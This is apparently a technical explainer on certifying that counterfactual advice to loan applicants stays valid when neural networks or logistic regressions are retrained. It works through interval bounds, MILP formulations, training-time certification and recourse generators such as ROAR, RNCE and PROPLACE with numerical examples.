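M is a constant larger than any value that can occur. When ξ = 0, the second constraint has no effect, and v must lie between the lowest and highest weighted sums. When ξ = 1, the second constraint forces v to 0, and the third allows this only if the weighted sum can be zero or less. The fourth then has no effect because M is so large. The output layer has the same upper and lower limits but no ReLU. The solver then minimises or maximises the score subject to all the constraints.

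The program uses only the two ends of each weight's interval, which is enough because some choice of weights in the box produces each value of v between the limits. The weights are not variables, since each would then multiply an unknown hidden value and the constraints would no longer be linear. Every unit in a layer uses the same variables for the previous layer, so the solver cannot give h_0 different values for different units. In the copying example, the solver finds the exact range, −0.424 to 0.424.

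Interval propagation is still useful as a first step. It gives a safe value for M; a value that is too small would exclude real outputs and make the bound unsound. It also identifies units that are on in every model or off in every model, which need no yes-or-no variable. At (2.6, 2) this covers both hidden units, so an ordinary linear program is enough. At (2.1, 2) it covers neither, which leaves four on-off patterns. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units could have up to 2^64 patterns, although a good solver rules out most of them in large groups.

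#### Features that can be negative

The printed constraints are correct only if the incoming values are not negative. The product of weight and value is lowest at W_1 − δ and highest at W_1 + δ when v_1 is positive, but the reverse is true when v_1 is negative. Values from hidden units are never negative, because they have passed through a ReLU. Input features can be negative unless the bank scales them suitably. In their 2022 experiments, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each continuous feature so that its values in the data ran from 0 to 1, and they encoded the other features as zeros and ones. Even with this scaling, a new applicant whose income is below the lowest in the data has a negative value for that feature.

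Many lenders standardise features instead, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so about half of the values are negative. For the input (−2, −2.6) in the example network, the sum entering h_0 is 0.6, and its true range is 0.14 to 1.06, the same range as at (2.6, 2). The printed constraints require h_0 to be at least 1.06 and at most 0.14, so the solver reports that no solution exists.

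Features of mixed sign are more dangerous, because the program runs normally but returns a range that is too narrow, so a certificate based on it could be false. At (1, −0.8), the sum entering h_0 ranges from 1.62 to 1.98, but the printed constraints allow only 1.78 to 1.82, a ninth of the true width.

The correction is easy when the input is known. The constraints in the first layer can use the limits from the logistic regression formula, which are δ(‖x‖_1 + 1) either side of the present sum. If the program also has to choose the input, as it might when searching for an explanation, each feature that could be positive or negative needs another yes-or-no variable for its sign. Shifting the features until they are all positive would make the printed constraints valid, but a box of the same radius would then contain different models.

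### Bounding the difference between the scores

Comparing separate ranges made little difference in the three-class example, but it can prevent certification even when an exact solver computes the ranges. At (2.5, 2) in the two-unit network, h_0 ranges from 0.05 to 0.95 and h_1 is always 0. The exact minimum of the approval score is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the exact maximum of the refusal score is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The ranges overlap, so the verdict is undecided.

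But the first figure requires h_0 = 0.05 and the second h_0 = 0.95. In any one model,

y_0 − y_1 = (a − b)h_0,

where a is the weight from h_0 to y_0 and b is the weight from h_0 to y_1. Since a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Every model in the box approves the applicant. The table compares the two tests:

| Input | Approval score y_0 | Refusal score y_1 | Difference y_0 − y_1 | Separate ranges | Difference |
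|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 2) | −0.031 to 0.592 | −0.051 to 0.392 | −0.372 to 0.612 | undecided | undecided |
| (2.5, 2) | 0.045 to 1.045 | −0.095 to 0.095 | 0.040 to 1.140 | undecided | certified |
| (2.6, 2) | 0.126 to 1.166 | −0.106 to 0.106 | 0.112 to 1.272 | certified | certified |

The choice of test affects how much the applicant has to change. If she keeps x_1 at 2, the test on the difference certifies any x_0 above 2.444, while the test on separate ranges requires at least 2.571. If her x_0 starts at 1, the second test requires an increase about 9 per cent larger, only because the bank compared separate ranges instead of using the difference.

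For k classes, the MILP test of Jiang and colleagues solves k problems, one for the lowest score of the desired class and one for the highest score of each other class. Sosnin and colleagues also compare separate ranges. Minimising the difference between the desired class's score and each other class's score takes only k − 1 problems, uses the same constraints and is never less precise. In interval propagation, the equivalent step is to subtract the two sets of output weights before multiplying by the hidden values. A network with a single output, which accepts when its score is at least zero, doesn't need this change because it has no second score to compare.

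Thin margins also depend on rounding. Xie and Alanwar state their certificates for exact arithmetic, not for a network that runs on 32-bit numbers. They recheck most of the certificates with lower ends rounded down and upper ends rounded up.

### How hard the exact problem is

Marzari and colleagues proved that deciding whether a box contains both a model that accepts an input and one that refuses it is NP-complete. Given the two models, a yes answer is easy to check by running the input through both. Finding them is at least as hard as any other problem whose yes answers are easy to check in this sense.

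The proof shows that a method for solving this problem would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Marzari and colleagues use the network's weights to represent the assignment. An earlier proof used the inputs, which does not work here because the input is the applicant's fixed set of features.

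Each variable has a small group of units in which one weight can be 0 or δ and the next can be 1/δ. The second weight scales up the first, so the group outputs 0 for false or 1 for true. The first weight can also take values between 0 and δ, which would represent neither true nor false, so a second group of units checks that the output is exactly 0 or 1.

Further groups imitate "not" and "or". Their weights can also move, so their outputs are only approximately 0 or 1, and the proof has to show that the two ranges never overlap. An unsatisfied clause produces at most 8δ + 2δ², and a satisfied one produces between 1 − 4δ − 4δ² and 1. At a radius of δ = 0.05, the first range ends at 0.405 and the second starts at 0.79. The last unit adds up the outputs and reaches 0.5 only if every variable is exactly true or false and every clause produces exactly 1. The box therefore contains an accepting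 model if and only if the formula has a solution. The proof works for any radius below 0.08, so a small radius alone does not make the problem easy.

No method can solve every case exactly in time polynomial in the size of the network, unless P equals NP (that is, unless every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve). This is a worst-case result and does not show that the networks lenders use are hard cases. The networks in the proof are artificial, with weights as large as 1/δ beside weights near zero. A solver may be quick on a real network in which most units are settled. For a single hidden layer, one interval pass gives the exact answer whatever the width.

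The proof also does not rule out methods that sometimes return "undecided". Interval propagation is fast and never certifies bad advice, and the theorem implies only that it must fail to certify some good advice. One model that outputs a refusal is enough to show that the advice is not robust, and checking it takes a single pass. Nobody knows of a way to prove robustness that is always so short.

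Splitting the box can refine an undecided verdict. Cutting a weight's interval in half gives tighter bounds for each half, and the advice is certified for the whole box once it is certified for every part. Marzari and colleagues did this for a small network with random weights and a radius of 0.115. After seven rounds of splitting, about 92 per cent of the smaller boxes were certified, and ten were still undecided. A network with thousands of weights can need far too many parts, so they propose sampling models from the box instead, which gives a guarantee for most models in the box but not all.

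### Ranges for feature attributions

The same arithmetic can bound another kind of explanation, feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its influence on the score. Often this number is the derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the feature changes. If the derivative for income is positive, a slightly higher income would raise the score. Retraining can change these numbers without changing the decision, and a model's owner can do the same to hide the model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

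Wicker and colleagues bound the derivatives in two passes. The forward pass gives the range of the sum entering each hidden unit. The backward pass multiplies the weight intervals along each route from the output to the feature, together with a factor for each ReLU. This factor is 1 if the unit is on in every model, 0 if it is off in every model, and the interval [0, 1] if it could be either. The two passes together take about as much computation as four ordinary passes through the network.

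At (2.6, 2) in the example network, h_0 is on and h_1 is off for every model in the box. There, x_0 affects the approval score only through h_0, so the derivative of the score with respect to x_0 lies in [0.9, 1.1] × [0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21]. Raising x_0 slightly therefore helps the applicant under every model in the box, and by a similar amount.

At (2.1, 2) both hidden units are unsettled. The route through h_0 contributes between 0 and 1.21. The route through h_1, whose output weight is between −0.1 and 0.1, contributes between −0.11 and 0.11. The derivative therefore lies in [−0.11, 1.32], and its sign is unsettled. This range is slightly too wide, because the weights needed for a contribution of −0.11 through h_1 would switch h_1 off. The true lower limit is about −0.105, so in some models in the box the approval score falls when x_0 rises.

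These ranges can also rule out a misleading explanation. At (2.6, 2) the derivative for x_1 lies in [−1.21, −0.81]. Suppose an owner wants an attribution of 0 for x_0 and −1 for x_1, to suggest that x_0 plays no part. The closest values within the ranges are 0.81 and −1, so the mean squared error from the target is at least 0.81²/2, or about 0.33, for every model in the box. Wicker and colleagues used this test on networks that classify medical images, letting each weight change by up to 2.5 per cent of its size. They could certify explanations only for networks trained with certification in mind. On chest X-rays, an ordinary network withstood most of the attacks they tried, but they could not certify its explanations.

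These intervals are proportional to the weights, so a weight of zero cannot move. In the example network, an allowance of 10 per cent gives the weights of 1 and −1 the same intervals as before but keeps the two zero weights at zero. The derivative at (2.1, 2) then lies in [0, 1.21], so no model in the set lowers the approval score when x_0 rises.

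## How large the set of weights must be to cover retraining

A certificate is useful only if the bank has reason to expect its next model to lie inside the box. The bank can measure how far past updates moved the weights, or train a sample of possible successors and use it to predict the range of the rest. It can also calculate how far a permitted change to the data could move each weight during training.

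### Measuring past updates

Jiang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves a network's parameters on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending and two kinds of consumer credit. They trained a network on half of each dataset, then fine-tuned it on growing shares of the other half. For each share they fine-tuned five networks and averaged their distances from the original, with distance defined as the largest change to any parameter. The averages rose from 0 to about 0.3 as the share grew, and they differed between datasets. A bank that knows how quickly it collects new cases could use such measurements to choose a radius for the set of weights. If a tenth of the new data takes three months to arrive, the bank would use the radius measured at 10 per cent for advice that must last three months.

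The average is a poor basis for a guarantee because a box with that radius leaves out at least one of the five networks unless all five distances are equal. The largest of the five distances is a better choice, but the next update's distance may exceed it. If each of the six distances is equally likely to be the largest, the probability of this is one in six. To reduce it to one in twenty, the bank needs records of 19 updates.

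The applicant may also return after several updates. If each update changes every weight by at most δ, then k updates change each weight by at most kδ in total. No smaller radius is safe, because every update might move the same weight by δ in the same direction. If the directions were random, the total change would typically be nearer to δ√k, which for twelve monthly updates is about 3.5δ instead of 12δ. But retraining on a steadily changing population may well move the weights in the same direction each time.

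As the radius grows, the applicant must change her features more. In the logistic regression with weights (−1, 1), the applicant at (0.7, 0.5) had to raise her second feature to about 0.856 for a certificate with radius 0.1. To cover two such updates, with radius 0.2, she must raise it to 1.05. This is impossible if the feature runs from 0 to 1, so she has to change her first feature as well. For a ReLU network with a single output, there is also a limit on the radius that any certificate can cover. Once the radius exceeds the absolute value of every output weight and the output bias, the box contains a network in which all of these are negative. Hidden values are never negative, so that network rejects every applicant and no advice can be certified. If the largest output parameter is 1 and each update adds 0.3 to the radius, no certificate can cover four updates.

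The bank has to assume a total change of kδ only when it gives the advice. When the applicant returns, the bank can measure the actual change, which may be much smaller. It could also enforce the condition by not letting any weight leave its interval during fine-tuning. This would guarantee that the certificate holds, but the bank could not switch to a very different model until the old advice expired.

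### Why training from scratch defeats small boxes

Training from scratch doesn't start from the current weights, so the new weights can be arbitrarily far from them, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Much of this distance may have no effect on the model's predictions.

In the two-unit network of the previous section, h_0 feeds the approval score and h_1 feeds the refusal score. Swapping the two units and their connections leaves every score unchanged, but it changes each first-layer weight by 2, from 1 to −1 or the reverse, and each output weight by 1. The radius in that example was 0.1, so the swapped network is outside the set, at 20 times the radius, even though it makes identical decisions.

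No advice can be certified over a box large enough to contain both versions. A box lets every weight move independently, so any box that contains both versions also contains the network with the first layer of one and the output layer of the other. That network swaps the approval and refusal scores, which reverses every decision except ties.

A network with two hidden layers of 32 units has 32! equivalent orderings of each layer, or about 7 × 10^70 in all, and training from a new random start is no more likely to produce the old ordering than any other. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the network's output unchanged, so there is no upper limit to the distance between the weights of two networks that compute the same function.

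Reordering a network's units doesn't change its decisions, so the bank can reorder the new network's units before comparing it with the old one. If any ordering puts the new weights inside the box, the certificate applies. But two networks trained from different starting weights may not have matching units, and then no ordering will bring their weights close.

Logistic regression has no hidden units to reorder, and with a standard penalty on large weights it has a single best solution, so training from scratch on similar data ends near the same weights. A bank with a neural network can get some of this benefit by retraining only the output layer. The hidden values h for a given applicant then stay the same, and the exact formula for logistic regression applies with h in place of x, so the lowest score is the current score minus δ(‖h‖_1 + 1).

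### A radius tuned to pass tests

For training from scratch, Jiang and colleagues tune the radius instead of treating it as a distance. They retrain a set of networks and generate certified advice with a very small radius. They then raise the radius, regenerating the advice each time, until all of it is valid on every retrained network. They used ten networks, five trained on both halves of the data and five on the first half with 1 per cent of the records removed. A bank does not yet have the future data when it gives advice, so they suggest that it could use only networks of the second kind.

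The tuned radii were much smaller than those measured for fine-tuning on a tenth of the new data. They matched the distance the weights move when the model is fine-tuned on only about 2 per cent of that data. Training from scratch usually moves the weights further than fine-tuning does, so if the radius measured how far the weights move, the tuned radii should have been larger.

Jiang and colleagues take the result to confirm that certificates are conservative. Comparing the worst change with typical ones partly supports this. Take a logistic regression with 100 features, all of size 1, and no bias. The worst change within a radius δ lowers the score by 100δ, while changes drawn uniformly at random from the same range typically move it by about 6δ. Advice with enough margin to survive the worst small change therefore also survives most random changes several times as large.

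This makes the certificate a useful test of whether advice is far enough past the decision boundary, but the proof covers only the networks in the small box, and the ten retrained networks were probably outside it. The evidence about those ten is empirical, and it is slightly optimistic because the same networks determined the radius. A fair check needs many more than ten new networks.

### Predicting the set from a sample of retrained models

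Privacy researchers have used retrained networks more systematically. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a network's decisions could reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data. Its criterion requires a network to classify an input the same way whether training used the full dataset or omitted any single record. A bank decision that meets this criterion would also stay the same if the bank deleted one person's record on request and retrained the network.

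Checking the effect of removing any one record directly means training one network without each record, plus the original. On the three datasets tested, that came to between 21,001 and 32,562 networks. Sphynx instead trains a sample of these networks and predicts an interval for each weight. The result, called a hyper-network, is an interval network whose intervals have different widths. Sphynx trains 400 networks at a time, each without one randomly chosen record, and stops when at least 90 per cent of the intervals have almost stopped changing.

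The smallest and largest values in the sample would make intervals that are too narrow, since the networks not yet trained may go beyond them. Sphynx therefore rescales and transforms the observed values of each weight, fits a smooth probability distribution to them, and cuts off a small share of each tail. If a network has n parameters and the permitted chance of error is α, each interval may miss with a probability of α/n. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of these probabilities,

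n × α/n = α.

This is the union bound, which holds however strongly the weights depend on one another. Reshef and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the hyper-network should contain a new network with at least 90 per cent probability.

The main weakness of the 90 per cent guarantee is that it assumes the fitted distribution has the right tails. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units has 10,000 weights between those layers alone, so each weight's interval may miss with a probability of at most one in 100,000. Sphynx trained between 2,024 and 2,536 networks of this size. A sample of that size contains almost no direct information about such rare values, so the ends of the intervals depend on the fitted distribution.

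In the experiments, the intervals had about the promised coverage. They contained 90 to 96 per cent of all the networks, compared with 55 to 84 per cent for intervals that ran from the smallest to the largest observed value. But they were also, on average, between 1.9 and 15 times as wide as necessary, depending on the network and dataset.

Sphynx then uses a MILP to look for the worst network in the set. This MILP is much like the one described earlier, but it uses each weight's own limits in place of W − δ and W + δ. Reshef and colleagues scale their features from 0 to 1, and they give a correction for networks with negative incoming values. If an incoming value can be as low as −a, the correction lowers the lower limit on the weighted sum by a times the width of the weight's interval and raises the upper limit by the same amount. This keeps the bounds sound without extra yes-or-no variables,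 but it can make them too wide when the value varies.

Sphynx's verdicts agreed with those from training and checking every network in 93.3 per cent of cases. In 5.5 per cent, Sphynx failed to certify a decision on which all the networks agreed, and in 1.1 per cent it certified a decision that at least one network would have changed. The checks covered a single input, every input within 0.05 of it in each feature, or every value of a sensitive feature such as sex. Training took two to three hours on one graphics processor instead of 19 to 52 hours, and each check took about a second or less.

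The false certificates are possible because the 90 per cent guarantee applies to one new network, while the privacy criterion applies to all of them. On the census data, with two layers of 100 units, the hyper-network contained 92.8 per cent of the 32,562 networks, leaving about 2,300 outside. The guarantee for a single network is the relevant one for a bank that expects to delete one record but doesn't know which. It doesn't protect against a deletion chosen to do harm, or cover two deletions.

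All the networks in these experiments shared one random seed. Reshef and colleagues chose this to show the effect of each record as clearly as possible, but it also helps keep the hidden units in the same order. If each network had a new seed, a given weight could belong to a unit with a different role each time, and its interval would have to cover the weight's values in all those roles.

### Running training itself on intervals

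Another way to derive the set, without sampling, is to follow every permitted change to the data through the training procedure. Gradient descent, the usual procedure, repeatedly calculates the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, called the gradient, and subtracts the gradient times a step size from the weight. If some of the data are known only to lie within intervals, the gradient is an interval too, and so is each new weight. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) carries out all of training this way.

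A model with one weight shows what happens. Let f(x) = wx, and train it with the mean squared error on the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, y), where y is 3 but may be wrong by up to 0.3. Write y = 3 + e. The gradient is

(2/3)(14w − 14 − 3e).

Start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first step gives w = 0.933 + 0.2e, so w lies within 0.06 of 0.933. The second step gives

w_2 = w_1 − 0.933w_1 + 0.933 + 0.2e = 0.996 + 0.213e,

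so the true range is 0.996 ± 0.064.

Interval arithmetic gives the same answer for the first step but not for the second, because it treats w_1 and the gradient as unrelated, although the gradient contains w_1. Subtracting one interval from another adds their radii. The radius of w_1 is 0.06, and the gradient contributes 0.933 × 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.116, so the total is 0.176, nearly three times the true figure. Most of the uncertainty in w_1 cancels, because a higher w_1 gives a larger gradient, which the step subtracts from w_1.

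The error compounds because each step multiplies the interval's radius by 1.933 and then adds 0.06. After ten steps the radius is about 47, while the true radius never exceeds 0.065. Lorenz and colleagues prove that the radius of every weight can only grow under this arithmetic. They also show that training on intervals can start to diverge once the interval for the weights overlaps the best values, since the direction of the next step is then uncertain.

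They conclude that training should take few steps and small ones, but smaller steps mean that training needs more of them. With a step size of 0.01, the example needs 56 steps to get as close to 1 as it did in two, and by then the computed radius is about 9.4. Fewer steps also did better in their own experiments, where raising the step size from 0.1 to 1 increased the share of test cases that they could certify as correct from 71 to 75 per cent.

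FullCert can handle only small changes to the data. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interleaved half circles, and on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. They allowed every feature of every training and test case to change by up to 0.001 on Two-Moons and 0.0001 on the digits. Three-layer networks trained from scratch reached a certified accuracy of 75 per cent on Two-Moons and 60 per cent on the digits, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. With two-layer networks on Two-Moons, certified accuracy fell from 83.9 per cent for changes of up to 0.0001 to 36.7 per cent for changes of up to 0.1. Certified accuracy rose with network size at first, but fell from 79 to 63 per cent when the layers grew from 30 to 40 units.

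#### Limiting how many records change

A bank can usually assume that only some of its data is wrong. The method of Sosnin and colleagues, whose linear bounds appeared earlier, allows changes to at most n records in each batch, the group of records used for one training step. For each weight, it finds the n records whose changes could raise the gradient most and the n whose changes could lower it most. This is sound but cautious, because the worst records for one weight are seldom the worst for another, and a real change must involve the same records for every weight.

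*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to deletion. It finds the highest possible average gradient after n deletions by removing the n lowest gradients and averaging the rest. In the three-point example with y = 3 and w = 0, the points' gradients are −2, −8 and −18. Deleting one point leaves an average between −13 and −5, so the first step leads to a weight between 0.5 and 1.3. A single deletion usually has far less effect in a batch of thousands than in this batch of three.

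Allowing records to be replaced with arbitrary new ones requires a change to training, because a single record with extreme values could otherwise move a weight any distance. Clipping each record's gradient to between −κ and κ, for some chosen κ, ensures that n new records change the sum of gradients by at most nκ in either direction. The bank must then train the model it uses with the same clipping.

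The most encouraging results concern fine-tuning. Sosnin and colleagues took a network that recognises abnormal retinal scans and retrained its final layers to include a disease it had not seen. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy as long as fewer than about 600 labels in each batch could be wrong. They also fine-tuned the last layers of a network that steers a car. They kept the earlier layers fixed in both tests, and they report that useful guarantees often need larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual.

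#### Exact steps and exact training runs

Later work addresses the loss of cancellation. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes each complete training step as an optimisation problem and finds the smallest and largest value each weight can have after it. Because the problem contains both the old weight and the gradient that depends on it, intervals can shrink as well as grow. The method keeps only these intervals between steps and allows the uncertain data to take different values in each step. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) remove that freedom by describing the whole training run exactly.

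In the one-weight example, the difference between these two depends on the step size. At 0.15 each step overshoots, so a high value of y pushes the weight up in the first step and makes the gradient pull it down more strongly in the second. The table gives the radius after two steps:

| Method | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.176 | 0.306 |
| Exact bounds for each step | 0.064 | 0.126 |
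| Exact bounds for the whole run | 0.064 | 0.054 |

On Two-Moons with changes of up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert had a certified accuracy of 81.4 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for FullCert and 69.0 per cent for the method of Sosnin and colleagues. With changes of 0.001 or less, all three were within two percentage points of each other.

MIBP-Cert can also describe errors that are not small numerical changes, such as missing values, which are also found in lenders' records. Lorenz and colleagues tested it on a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had left questions unanswered. When they let the missing answers about mental health take any valid value, 98.6 per cent of the predictions for test cases could not change, and when they did the same for every missing answer, 95.8 per cent could not. However, the model was right only about 56 per cent of the time, so many of the predictions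 guaranteed not to change were wrong.

This precision takes a lot of computation. The method solves two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, so the 1,761-parameter network mentioned at the start would require 3,522 per step. In one test, a larger batch and a larger permitted change raised the number of cases the solver had to examine in the first two steps from 4 to 174,552. An exact program for the whole run is even larger because it needs a copy of all the weights for every step. Sosnin and colleagues therefore propose looser versions and versions that consider only a few steps at a time.

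#### Which retraining this covers

All these methods compare training runs that differ only in their data. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) state that the runs must have the same starting weights, the same order of records, and the same settings, including the number of steps. A bank can meet these conditions by saving and reusing the seed and the order. When it deletes a record, it must leave a gap in that record's batch, because moving the later records up would change the order.

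Under these conditions, the derived intervals cover corrections to records and a limited number of deletions or replacements. They do not cover a fresh seed, which mattered more than new records in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark. Sosnin and colleagues note that their framework could relax the conditions, but this would require more computation and give looser bounds. In the one-weight example, if the starting weight could be anything from −1 to 1, two actual training steps would reduce that uncertainty to ±0.004, while plain intervals would enlarge it to ±3.7. Exact bounds would solve the problem for this model, which has a single best weight, but not for a network with hidden units, because different starting weights can lead to different orderings of the units, and any box that contains them all has to be large.

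## Finding counterfactual explanations that pass the check

Once a bank has chosen a radius, it needs advice that every model in the box accepts. Ordinary generators almost never produce any. Jiang and colleagues' 2024 benchmark included a method that uses a MILP to find the nearest acceptable input. At a radius of 0.02, none of its advice passed the check on any of the four datasets, because such inputs lie on the decision boundary, where a small change to the model can reverse the decision.

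The bank should instead look for the nearest input that passes. For the logistic regression with weights (−1, 1), no bias and a radius of 0.1, the worst model in the box has weights (−1.1, 0.9) when both features are positive, so advice passes exactly when 0.9x_2 ≥ 1.1x_1. For the refused applicant at (0.7, 0.5), the shortest change that passes is the cut of 0.291 in her first feature found earlier. A network with hidden layers has no such formula, so the bank can check any one input but needs a way to choose which inputs to check.

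### ROAR: minimising the worst loss

Upadhyay and colleagues proposed the first method in 2021, under the name ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse). It searches for the x′ that minimises

(largest loss at x′ over the permitted model changes) + λ × (cost of moving from x to x′).

The loss is small when a model accepts x′ with a high score, and λ sets the weight on the applicant's cost. ROAR finds the model change that most increases the loss at the current x′, then moves x′ slightly in the direction that most reduces the total under that changed model. It repeats these two steps until the total stops falling.

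For a neural network, ROAR first uses LIME, which samples inputs near the applicant and fits a linear model to the network's scores. The permitted changes then apply to the linear model's coefficients. Limiting those changes to 0.1 does not limit changes to the network's weights to 0.1, so ROAR's advice has no certificate even when the search succeeds.

The result also depends heavily on λ. In the logistic regression example, with the usual logarithmic loss, ROAR lowers the first feature until 1.1/(1 + e^z) equals λ, where z is the score in the worst model. With λ = 0.6, it stops near (0.57, 0.5), which even the present model rejects. With λ = 0.5, it recommends a change of 0.46. With λ = 0.1 and features that run from 0 to 1, it moves the applicant to (0, 1), a total change of 1.2. Only λ = 0.55 gives the shortest change that passes. The loss keeps falling as the score rises, so with a small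 λ ROAR recommends a much larger change than acceptance requires.

The search can also fail. Kayastha and Jabbari show that earlier algorithms, including ROAR, can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Kyaw and colleagues compared ROAR with the optimal algorithm for the same box on logistic regressions. ROAR's objective, the combination of loss and weighted cost described earlier, ranged from 5 per cent above the optimum to about 20 times the optimum. When λ was very small, ROAR changed every feature, while the optimal algorithm changed only a few. On neural networks, the two algorithms' objectives were within about 7 per cent of each other, because the "optimal" algorithm also works on a linear stand-in in that setting.

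Even so, ROAR greatly improved on methods that ignore retraining. Upadhyay and colleagues trained logistic regressions on small business loans and retrained them on data that included later years. After retraining, 31 per cent of the advice from Wachter and colleagues' gradient search was still valid, compared with 98 per cent of ROAR's advice, which also required slightly smaller changes on average. The results were weaker for neural networks on German credit data, where only 78 per cent of ROAR's advice was valid on the original network and 72 per cent on a network trained on corrected records.

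### Adding the check to an existing generator

The simplest certified method wraps a generator that the bank already has. It runs the generator, checks the result over the box, and returns the result if it passes. If not, it changes a setting to push the next result further past the boundary and runs the generator again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

In 2022 Jiang and colleagues ran three generators in rounds, adjusting a different setting for each. For the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, they raised the target score in steps of 0.1 and tried four weights on distance at each step. For Proto, which pulls the search towards typical members of the desired class, they raised the minimum lead in probability required for that class. For the MILP method, they required the weighted sum z to be at least ε instead of 0, and increased ε by 0.2 each time. The three took 25, 6 and 35 rounds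 on average.

In the logistic regression example, the MILP method might first return (0.7, 0.7), which fails the check. With ε = 0.2 it might return (0.7, 0.9), which passes. The applicant must then make a change of 0.4, although 0.291 would have been enough. Smaller steps would reduce the excess but not always remove it, because the generator does not favor the first feature. Both features raise the present model's score equally fast and differ only in how they affect the check.

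The wrapper is incomplete, meaning it can fail to find certified advice that exists. It relies on a higher score in the present model bringing a higher score in the worst one, which doesn't always happen. For example, the input (0.8, 1) scores 0.2 in the present model and 0.02 in the worst, while (0.2, 0.35) scores lower in the present model, at 0.15, but higher in the worst, at 0.095. The 2022 version reported a failure when it ran out of rounds. The 2024 version returns its last candidate anyway, so a lender that uses it needs to record whether each piece of advice passed.

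The 2022 experiments also showed that moving an input further in the wrong direction leads to odd advice. On a diabetes dataset, wrapping the plain MILP method raised the share of its advice that was valid after retraining from 0 to 100 per cent. But the average distance rose from 0.049 to 0.212, and about three-quarters of the recommended inputs were outliers, unlike anyone in the data. On a credit dataset, validity rose from 74 to 100 per cent while distance rose from 0.024 to 0.031, and there were no outliers.

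A bank can also use the check as a filter, generating varied explanations for an applicant and giving her those that pass, so that she can choose the one that suits her. Jiang and colleagues generated 20 varied explanations for each of five refused applicants and counted how many passed as the radius grew.

### RNCE: starting from people in the training data

To keep the advice realistic, the 2024 paper introduced Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations, or RNCE, which starts from inputs that really occurred. It works in four steps:

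1. Collect the training points that the present model accepts.
2. Store them in a k-d tree, a structure that divides the data one feature at a time so that a search for near neighbours can skip most points.
3. Take the point nearest to the applicant and check it over the box. If it fails, take the next nearest, and continue until one passes.
4. Optionally, move from that point back towards the applicant in small steps, checking each one, and keep the nearest that passes.

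Suppose the training data in the logistic regression example contain three accepted points: (0.7, 0.8), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.5). The first is the nearest, at a distance of 0.3, but it scores −0.05 in the worst model and fails. The second passes, at a distance of 0.5. Moving back along the line in steps of 5 per cent reaches (0.63, 0.78), a distance of 0.35. (The printed procedure measures each new step from the last successful point, so its steps grow longer, and it would stop at 0.36.)

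RNCE is complete if at least one accepted training point passes the check, because it will eventually reach that point. It is also sound, because it returns only advice that has passed. The certified advice it finds may not be the nearest. If no training point passes, RNCE returns nothing, even if certified inputs exist elsewhere.

If the bank skips the fourth step, its advice is an earlier customer's actual record, which it may not be free to disclose. If it includes the step, the line search moves every feature in the same proportion, even yes-or-no features, so the advice can be impossible to follow, such as being 70 per cent of the way from tenant to homeowner. Rounding such values could invalidate the certificate, so the bank would have to repeat the check. Kyaw and colleagues found that rounding made the highest levels of worst-case validity unreachable on German credit data, at least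 with the settings they tried.

### PROPLACE: alternating between points and models

Jiang, Lan and colleagues designed PROPLACE (Provably RObust and PLAusible Counterfactual Explanations) to search a whole region instead of a line. The method first finds the k nearest training points that pass the check. It then searches the convex hull of these points and the applicant's own input, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The region needs to include the applicant's input because the certified neighbours often lie far past the boundary, and a region built from them alone would contain only counterfactuals far from the applicant.

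PROPLACE then keeps a list of models, which at first contains only the current one, and repeats two steps. The outer step finds the nearest point in the region that every model on the list accepts. The inner step finds the model in the box that gives this point its lowest score. If that model accepts the point, so does every other model in the box, and the search ends. Otherwise, PROPLACE adds the model to the list.

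With k = 2 in the example, the region is a triangle with corners at (0.7, 0.5), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.5). The first outer step might return (0.5, 0.5), which the present model barely accepts. The worst model, with weights (−1.1, 0.9), scores this point −0.1 and is added to the list. The second outer step returns (0.409, 0.5), which the worst model scores exactly 0, and the search ends with the shortest certified change.

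| Method | Advice | Distance | Score in the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest acceptable input | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Wrapper around that method | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Nearest accepted training point | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| RNCE | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| RNCE with line search | (0.63, 0.78) | 0.35 | 0.009 |
| PROPLACE | (0.409, 0.5) | 0.291 | 0 |

Two rounds are enough here because the same model is the worst for every point with positive features. In a network, each new point may have a different worst model. Jiang, Lan and colleagues prove that the search still ends if it requires a small margin. Suppose a point falls short of the required score by more than t on some model. Every later point must reach the required score on that model, so its score there must be more than t higher than the earlier point's. If the score can change by at most L per unit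 of distance, the points are more than t/L apart, and only a finite number can fit in a bounded region.

The proof shows that the search ends within (2RL/t + 1)^d rounds for d features and a region of radius R. With 20 features and 2RL/t = 10, that limit is about 7 × 10^20 rounds, which is too large to guarantee that the search ends in a practical time. The outer program also grows with each model added to the list, because each one requires its own copy of the network's units and their yes-or-no variables.

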